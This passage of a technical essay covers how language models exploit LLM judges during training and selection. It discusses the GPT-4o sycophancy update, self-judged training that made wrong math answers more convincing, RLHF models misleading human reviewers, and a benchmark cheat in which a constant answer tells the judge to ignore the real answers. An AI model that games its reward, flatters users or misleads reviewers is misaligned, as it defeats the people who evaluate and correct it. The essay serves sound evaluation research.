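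The science results are stronger evidence than the medical ones, where the gains are small compared with the variation between repeats. Yang and colleagues repeated only the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second. Their table includes the first score, and the second is no better than training without dropout. The same problem affects their refinement, Block Dropout, which removes near-duplicate criteria together so that a surviving copy can't keep rewarding the same trick. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs it scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout scored 26.2.

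Dropout also doesn't replace stopping at the peak. The peak scores were nearly the same with and without it, and the 8B science policy still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The best checkpoint of the science run without dropout scored 67.5, ten points more than the late average of the best dropout run. A developer who can find the peak therefore gains little from dropout. It is more useful when a run may continue past the peak, and 30 to 50% is a reasonable rate. It can't help against a bias that raises the judge's verdict on every criterion, since the bias still affects whichever criteria remain.

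### A stopping procedure and its costs

A developer can combine these results as follows:

1. Set aside several hundred prompts that resemble the intended use and don't appear in training, and choose a reference judge. How far to trust that judge is a separate problem.
2. Have both judges grade the starting policy on these prompts twice, with fresh answers each time, to learn how much the scores vary by chance.
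3. Save a checkpoint every 20 steps or so, and grade the checkpoints at regular intervals with both judges, always on the same prompts.
4. Read some answers whenever the training judge's score rises but the reference score doesn't.
5. Stop when two evaluations in a row fall below the best reference score by more than twice the standard error of the difference, or when the planned compute runs out.
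6. Go back to a checkpoint from around the peak.

The reference judge can be a large expense. Yang and colleagues report that theirs cost about 20 times as much as the training judge for the same text. Their science runs covered 29,418 prompts about 1.3 times with 16 answers each, so the training judge graded about 610,000 answers. If the reference judge grades 368 answers at each of 30 checkpoints, it grades about 11,000 in total. Assuming all gradings are equally long, that costs 36% as much as the training judge. At 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the two judges would cost about the same.

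The developer can save money by having the reference judge grade only every third checkpoint and keeping the others. When a decline appears, the reference judge grades the skipped checkpoints around the peak. The disadvantage is that training runs further past the peak before the decline is confirmed. If the peak comes at step 240, confirmation takes about 40 more steps when the reference judge grades every 20 steps, and about 120 when it grades every 60. Those steps use compute but don't damage the result, because the checkpoint from the peak still exists. For rubric-based rewards, the developer can use the log-probability signal of Mahmoud and colleagues to help decide when to grade more often.

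If the peak comes before the policy has improved much, more careful stopping won't help. The developer then needs a smaller b, which in practice means using a stronger judge or repairing the rubric.

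## Selecting checkpoints, prompts and model versions by judge score

A developer who picks the highest-scoring checkpoint from a training run is optimizing against the judge, even though no weights change. Part of the winning checkpoint's score is usually judge error in its favour. The same happens when a developer picks the best-scoring prompt, training-data mixture or model version. These choices are all best-of-n selection applied to whole systems instead of single answers, so they can exploit the judge's errors.

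### Twenty equally good checkpoints

Suppose a judge grades twenty equally good checkpoints on a few hundred prompts each. Their scores will differ partly because of measurement noise, which comes from the particular prompts and answers and has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's bias also inflates some scores more than others, because some checkpoints praise themselves more often, and this inflation has a standard deviation of 1 point too. If the noise and the inflation are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of twenty normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 2.6 points better than average.

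Noise and bias each account for 1.3 points of this lead. When the developer grades the winning checkpoint on new prompts with the same judge, the noise disappears. The bias remains because the checkpoint's responses still contain self-praise, which the judge still scores higher.

| Candidates | Apparent lead of the winner | Lead on fresh prompts, same judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
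| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Grading more prompts increases the effect of judge bias on selection. With four times as many prompts, the noise falls to 0.5 points and the winner's apparent lead falls to 2.1, but the part of that lead due to bias rises from 1.3 to 1.7. With less noise, selecting by judge score more reliably picks the checkpoint whose score is most inflated.

Selecting by judge score is still worthwhile if the candidates differ in quality. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner scores 3.2 points above average and is actually 1.1 points better. As with single answers, little of the lead is real when quality hardly varies, as may happen near the peak of a run.

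The calculation treats the checkpoints as independent. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run behave similarly, so twenty of them are probably equivalent to fewer independent ones. Separately trained versions, or prompts written in different styles, are closer to independent.

### What a protected test set guarantees

The noise half of the problem has a well-developed theory. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when an analyst repeatedly uses the same test data and lets earlier results determine what to try next. It cites a simulation by Freedman in which an analyst selects the variables that look predictive in a dataset, then fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression shows statistically significant relationships even when none exist. Tuning settings and deciding when to stop training carry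 the same risk.

Their remedy is a reusable holdout. The developer works freely with one set of prompts and can reach a second, protected set only through a program. For each candidate, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms this. If they are far apart, it returns the protected set's average with calibrated random noise added. Because the developer learns so little about the protected prompts, later choices can't fit their peculiarities. The number of candidates the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the protected set, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting stays within roughly the square of that size.

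Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on counting bits. If everything the developer has learned from the test set fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories. The chance that the next evaluation is misleading is then at most 2ᵏ times the chance on fresh data. Ten pass-or-fail answers multiply it by at most 1,024, so a risk of one in a million becomes at most about one in a thousand.

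The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's 2015 rule for competition leaderboards, also limits what entrants learn. It shows a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Russo and Zou show that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where σ is the noise in each score and I is the information, in nats, that the choice carries about the scores. A choice among twenty checkpoints carries at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so with 1 point of noise the average overstatement is at most 2.4 points, compared with the 1.3 calculated above.

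All of these results ensure that a judge's score on the test prompts is close to the average score it would give on all prompts of that kind. But that average includes the judge's bias. Even an unlimited supply of protected prompts would remove only the noise from the winner's lead, and the developer needs a different judge to find how much of the remaining lead comes from bias.

### Constant answers that won benchmarks

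In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked GPT-4-1106-Preview, a judge model from 2023, with "null models" that gave the same answer to every prompt. Answers that simply claimed to be accurate and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The answer that worked imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore the real answers and a fake task with two empty answers. The judge mistook the fake comparison for the real one and named the null model as the winner.

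Zheng and colleagues then improved this answer by random search. They made small changes to the text at its start and kept each change that made the judge more likely to prefer the null model. They needed only the judge's responses, not its weights or gradients. For AlpacaEval, the search ran for 384 steps on ten prompts from another dataset.

| Benchmark | Hand-written constant answer | After random search | Best verified model, October 2024 |
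|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search never used the benchmarks' prompts, so replacing those prompts with new ones would not have exposed the cheat. A reusable holdout would also have confirmed the scores. AlpacaEval's length correction favours short answers, so it raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

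These numbers are out of date and don't show how often the same trick would work on current judges. Anyone who read a few of the answers would also have noticed the trick at once, but Zheng and colleagues warn that someone determined to cheat could use a language model to write answers that are harder to detect.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

In 2025, selection among whole models became the subject of a public dispute. On Chatbot Arena, visitors act as the judge by voting between pairs of answers. The site calculates scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

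Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and published a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

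To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, because the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed variants differ. The paper gives this gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

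Each identical copy had a published margin of about 21 points either way. If these margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. The observed gap of 17 is therefore unremarkable, as Arena says. But the best of 27 identical variants, measured this imprecisely, would score about 21 points too high, so private testing can distort a new model's rank until enough new votes come in.

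Arena goes further and argues that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model. That follows only if votes measure quality. If visitors favour flattery or attractive formatting, the variant that offers the most of either will win the private test and keep its lead, because new votes come from people with the same tastes. The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions is about twice its standard error, which suggests a real preference among visitors but doesn't show that the preferred version was better.

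In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company can still look at dozens of private scores before deciding which model to release.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena instead planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Waiting for new votes removes the noise. Publishing every score shows readers how many variants a company chose from, which they need to know to judge how much the winner's score may be inflated. Neither measure corrects for the voters' tastes.

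In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data mixtures with different shares of conversations from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from 0 to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks. A developer choosing a mixture by Arena-Hard score would pick the 70% version and might believe the model had improved generally. Some of the gain may be real, since the training conversations resemble the test prompts. Arena points out that a result on Arena-Hard is weak evidence about votes on Chatbot Arena itself.

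### Searching over prompts and agents

A prompt is easy to optimize, because a program can rewrite it, test the new version and keep whichever scores higher. Wahi describes a case from a production system, first reported in another of Wahi's 2026 papers. A revised prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

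Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against a judge: changing the weights, selecting among outputs and revising a prompt. A small calculation with five possible answers to one prompt shows that none of the three is safest in general.

| Answer | Base rate | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
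| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average quality starts at 0.31. Judge A overrates two rare answers, d and e. Best-of-n with this judge raises quality to 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it to 0.10 at n = 1,000, where nearly every selected answer is e. Under the exponential model of training, quality peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. With a restricted family of distributions, which stands in for prompts of limited length, quality ends at 0.60 because no distribution in the family can put all its weight on e.

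Judge B overrates the worst answer, which is the most common one. Best-of-n therefore lowers quality from the start, to 0.18 with only two candidates. The prompt family does no better, with quality ending at 0.04. Limiting the prompt therefore protects against exploits that are hard to reach, but not against one that the model already produces half the time. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave like this simplified family.

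A limit on KL divergence bounds the change in a judge's average error, whether the answers change through training, selection or a new prompt. If the error varies over a range of M points, a divergence of d nats can change the average by at most M√(d/2). For an error between 0 and 0.5 points and a divergence of 0.1 nats, that is about 0.11 points. A cap on the number of edits to a prompt gives no such guarantee, because one added line can change every answer. However, a person can read a prompt and notice, for example, a test case copied into the instructions.

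Wahi also uses a canary, a test item that reveals tampering. The item is an impossible question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives the official answer may have seen the answer key, so a pass triggers an investigation. But a canary can't detect a prompt that only imitates the judge's vocabulary.

These methods also combine. A new prompt can make an exploit common enough for best-of-n to select it regularly, and training on the selected answers can then build it into the weights. A developer who checks each stage separately may miss this, so the combined system needs its own test.

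Competition results give some idea of how selected prompts and agents perform on new tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in industrial maintenance. The underlying model was fixed, but teams could change either the prompts that produced a plan or the code that carried it out. Each team had up to 50 attempts, and a language model graded the results. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and tested it on 11 hidden ones.

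In the planning track, the average score of the 20 selected entries fell from 54.0 to 42.7. We can't attribute all of this drop to selection, because the hidden scenarios involved new kinds of equipment and may have been harder. In the execution track, the average of 13 entries barely changed (54.5 to 53.2), but the ranking shifted. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

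The correlation between public and hidden execution scores was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores carried no signal, but with 13 entries the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The coarseness of the reported scores is a clearer problem. They are multiples of one eleventh, so one extra scenario was worth 9 points and could move an entry several places. With so few scenarios, much of a winner's lead is probably luck.

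### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

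The new version generally did well in tests on fixed datasets. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

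Selection may have played a part as well as training. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers made many candidate versions, and the company tested the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores on users. According to four employees, one version, known as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return every day. HH became the April update. OpenAI's own accounts don't describe this selection.

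If the report is right, users' immediate approval influenced the model twice, first as part of the training reward and then as the criterion for choosing a version. In that case, the A/B test resembled regrading with the training judge on fresh prompts, because the new users shared the same liking for flattery. A larger test would only have made the wrong result look more certain. The published accounts don't show how much the candidates differed in sycophancy, so how much of the problem came from selection is unknown.

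Going back to the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called that version too sycophantic as well. Choosing again from the same line of models can't remove a fault that they all share. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The second change matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure, since the testers' unease was the only warning in this case.

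### A procedure for choosing by score

A developer can't avoid choosing by score, but can limit how much bias the choices build up:

1. Record every choice that a judge's score decides, with the number of candidates, including discarded prompts and abandoned runs.
2. Use different judges for different choices.
3. Keep one judge out of all of them, and use it only on the finished system with new prompts.
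4. Read answers from the last few candidates, and let a serious objection from a reader block a release.

The record matters because inflation from successive choices adds up. Suppose a developer picks the best of 20 checkpoints, then the best of 5 prompts for it, then the best of 3 ways of filtering its answers. If noise and bias inflation each have a standard deviation of 1 point at every stage, the lasting inflation is 1.3 + 0.8 + 0.6, or 2.7 points. A single choice among 28 candidates would have produced only 1.4. The developer can roughly estimate the bias by measuring how much the gap between two judges' scores varies across candidates, beyond what noise explains.

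Rotating the judges stops one judge's bias from accumulating. In this example, a feature that only the first judge favours gains from the choice of checkpoint but not from the two later choices. Averaging all three judges at every stage would reduce the bias selected each time, but would leave no judge for an independent check. Both reductions in bias follow from the arithmetic and hold only to the extent that the judges' errors differ.

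The reference judge used to decide when to stop training has already influenced the choice of checkpoint, so it can't also be the unused judge. At the end, the developer can grade the finished system and an ordinary checkpoint on new prompts, once with the judge used for selection and once with the unused judge. In the twenty-checkpoint example, the winner's lead would fall from 2.6 points to 1.3 with the selection judge, and to about zero with the unused judge if its biases are unrelated to the selection judge's.

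If a developer tries other candidates because of a previously unused judge's result, that judge has started to influence the selection. One pass-or-fail verdict gives the developer only one bit of information, so responding to a single failure does little damage. After ten rounds of adjusting the system until it passes, the developer needs another unused judge.

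## Scoring a trained model with a judge it was not trained against

The easiest way to report a model's improvement is to give the change in the training judge's score, but that change has two parts:

gain in judge score = gain in quality + gain in inflation

If the judge used in training also scores the trained model, a gain of 5 points could be 5 points of quality, or 8 points of inflation (credit the answers don't deserve) combined with a 3-point loss of quality. Treating the gain as evidence of improvement is circular, because it assumes that the judge's errors stayed the same while training was selecting for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns developers never to evaluate a model only with the reward model that trained it.

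### What a second judge can settle

Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points under the judge it was trained against and by 2 points under a second judge that had no part in training. If the second judge shares none of the first one's biases, quality rose by 2 points and the other 3 are undeserved credit. But if the second judge gives half of the same undeserved credit, quality would have fallen by 1 point, with 6 points of undeserved credit from the training judge (−1 + 6 = 5) and 3 from the second (−1 + 3 = 2).

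The two scores depend on three unknowns: the change in quality, the change in inflation, and the fraction of that inflation that the second judge shares. If we knew the shared fraction s, we could calculate the quality gain:

quality gain = (second judge's gain − s × training judge's gain) / (1 − s)

| Shared fraction of inflation | Training judge's inflation | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2 |
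| 20% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | −1 |
| 60% | 7.5 | −2.5 |

Quality rose only if the shared fraction is less than the second judge's gain divided by the training judge's gain, which is 2/5, or 40%. If the second judge's gain had been 4, quality would have risen for any shared fraction below 80%.

The formula assumes that both judges use the same scale. If the second judge shrinks every difference in quality to 40% of its size, a real gain of 5 would also appear as 2. A developer can test for this by having both judges grade correct answers and copies of those answers with planted mistakes.

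### Estimating the shared errors

A judge from another company may still share many of the training judge's errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known better answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

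The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so a developer who picks one for its independence gets a much less accurate judge. Changing the type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two types.

These correlations describe errors on existing answers, but the formula uses the shared part of the inflation that training added. The direct way to estimate that part is to have experts grade a sample of answers from before and after training. If the experts' grades fall by 1 point while the two judges' scores rise by 5 and 2, inflation rose by 6 and 3, so the shared fraction is 50%.

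In that case the experts have already measured quality on the sample, but the second judge can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the change in quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the second judge measures each change with an error of 1.5 points. Experts who grade 200 prompts can estimate the average change with a standard error of 0.21. If the second judge grades 5,000 prompts and the developer subtracts its average error on the 200 prompts the experts graded, the standard error falls to about 0.12. Experts working alone would need to grade about 670 prompts to match that.

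### Self-judged training with a hidden answer check

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured both the inflation and how much of it other judges shared. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school math questions from the GSM8K dataset, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the cycle once. A program checked the final answers against the known solutions, but neither the judge nor the training process saw the results.

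On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After training, the judge overstated accuracy by 73.5 points, the figure Zhou emphasises. Most of that error, 50.7 points, existed before training, and training added about 23 points.

Two further tests suggest that the judge's reward was the cause. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overstatement hardly changed. On a sample of 128 questions, the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing, since the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after.

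Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. The last column compares the rise under each judge with the rise when the model judged itself.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rise relative to the self-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 60% |
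| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 35% |

The last column roughly estimates, from a single run, how much of the inflation on wrong answers each judge shared with the training judge. A larger judge from the same family shared most of it, and a judge from another family shared a third or more. None of these judges would have shown that accuracy had not improved. Even when Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed.

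Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer before scoring, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample. When it had to write down its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. A version that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as the training reward. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing to a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly less reliable.

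Extra computation by the judge may explain part of the improvement. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as the policy, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem could write up to 2,048 with its reasoning mode on.

The size of the effect also depends on Zhou's choice to switch off the policy's reasoning mode, which kept its accuracy artificially low. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so its overstatement can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, the policy got about 84% right on a related test, and after training the judge overstated accuracy by only 8.6 points. Inflation appeared in only three of the five Gemma runs. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models, and its evidence on trained policies comes mostly from school mathematics, so its percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for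 other systems.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, another single-author preprint, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in online training. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K using GRPO and fixed judges. The share of the smaller model's answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, no average gain in accuracy exceeded 4 points.

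Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have limited its improvement. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error. Its failure to improve in the judge runs doesn't show that the judges were the cause, because the same training recipe barely helped it even with a perfect reward.

### Does divergence prove exploitation?

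If the training judge's score rises while a reference judge's score stays flat, the policy may be exploiting the training judge. A constant offset between the judges can't explain the divergence, and Lyu and colleagues remove such offsets by measuring change from the start of training. They count an exploit only when the share of wrong answers that use it and pass the judge is at least 5 points above its initial level in two consecutive evaluations.

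But the reference judge's errors can also change as the answers change. Suppose the policy learns to put its answers in tables, which help readers, and the reference judge underrates tables by 3 points. If quality rises by 5 points, an accurate training judge's score rises by 5 and the reference judge's score rises by 2. These are the same two gains as before, but now the training judge is right.

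Two judges' scores can also diverge while their error rates stay fixed. Suppose both judges accept every right answer, but one also accepts 65% of wrong answers and the other 10%. When the policy gets 80% of answers right, the judges overstate its accuracy by 13 and 2 points. If the policy deteriorates until only 20% are right, they overstate it by 52 and 8 points. The gap between their scores grows from 11 points to 44, although neither judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than before.

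*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges generally overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and recommends measuring each judge's error separately for each model it grades. In a training run, that means measuring the judge's error on both the starting policy and the trained one. Disagreement between the training judge and the held-out judge is a good reason to investigate, but agreement does not rule out exploitation, since Zhou's larger Qwen judges largely agreed with the exploited one.

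### When people are the second judge

Human reviewers can also share a training judge's weaknesses. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Models trained on human judgments provided the reward for answers, while programs earned reward by passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

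The researchers then hired 35 reviewers for the questions and 10 students for the programs. The reviewers had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct answers barely increased.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After |
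|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers. They had two options, so guessing would have been more accurate. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of their wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

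Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never received the passages and that the policy received severely shortened ones. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the shortened text. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

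This failed replication covered only one of the three settings and had no human reviewers. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that developers often shorten texts and that people with little time can't check long passages either.

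The 2024 experiment still shows that a trained model can mislead people who are trying to find its mistakes, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the judge both have the information they need.

### Ranking the independent evidence

The sources below run from the one that can establish the most to the one that can establish the least.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main cost | Typical failure |
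|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | The model helps people do what they wanted | Time, large samples, risk to users | Measuring approval instead of results |
| Exact checks on a subset | Those answers are right | Tasks with known answers or good tests | The subset doesn't represent the rest |
| Blind expert review | Experts find the answers better | Experts' time | Reviewers miss errors or disagree |
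| Judges with references or tools | The answers match a trusted source or pass a check | Writing references, extra computation | Wrong or incomplete references |
| Judges from other model families | The gain isn't specific to one judge | A second round of grading | Shared errors |

Real outcomes are the first choice for scoring a trained model because they don't depend on how an answer looks. For programming advice, an outcome might be whether the fault returned within a month. But small improvements take large samples to detect. A developer needs about 13,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in returning faults from 10% to 9%. Users' ratings can't replace outcomes because they measure approval, which misled OpenAI in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

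Exact checks take little computation and are hard to game, but they can misread answers. Wang examined 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, and found that the program had extracted the final number incorrectly in 17 of them. Of these, 12 came from one combination of policy and judge, so the errors could have distorted that comparison. A larger problem is that a model can improve on questions with exact answers while its open-ended advice gets worse.

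For advice and writing, blind expert review is usually the best evidence available before release. It takes a lot of human work, and Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of it for a study of two tasks. Reviewers should see the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them, and have enough time to check the facts. They should also grade some answers twice, because people can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content had received ratings ranging from one end of the scale to the other. Yet according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major papers on RLHF don't report in their methods how well their human raters agreed.

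References and tools help a judge because they give it information that the policy can't change by writing more persuasively. The developer still has to check how well the judge uses them on answers the developer didn't use to write its instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

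A plain judge from another family comes last because it can fail in the same way as the training judge. Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy also fooled the judge of an unrelated benchmark. Such a judge is still worth using because it is cheap to run and catches exploits that work on only one model. If its scores show no gain, the developer has reason to look more closely before claiming one.

### What a report of gains should state

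A reader can judge a claimed improvement if the report gives:

1. The scores before and after training from every judge, on the same new prompts, with margins of error.
2. What each judge had already influenced, including the reward, the stopping point and the choice of checkpoint.
3. How the model generated its answers. At one checkpoint in Wang's study, accuracy rose by 23 points when the model sampled its answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the likeliest next token.
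4. The results of exact checks or blind expert review, with the number of answers, how the developer chose them, and how often the reviewers agreed.
5. Each judge's error on the trained model's own answers, and the shared fraction of inflation at which the gain would disappear.
6. The number of training runs, including those that failed, and the result of the same recipe with a trusted reward where one exists.

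Margins of error should be calculated with each prompt as one observation, however many judges grade it. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers using ten judges and samples of 100 prompts. In one category of questions, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, while treating each prompt as one observation gave one in only 52%.

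For the model with gains of 5 and 2, a developer without other evidence could report both numbers and add that quality improved only if the second judge shares less than 40% of the inflation in the first judge's score. Suppose experts then grade 200 pairs of answers blind and find that quality fell by 1 point, with a 95% margin of error of 0.4. The report should give that loss as the main result and the two judges' gains as evidence of how far their scores had drifted from quality.
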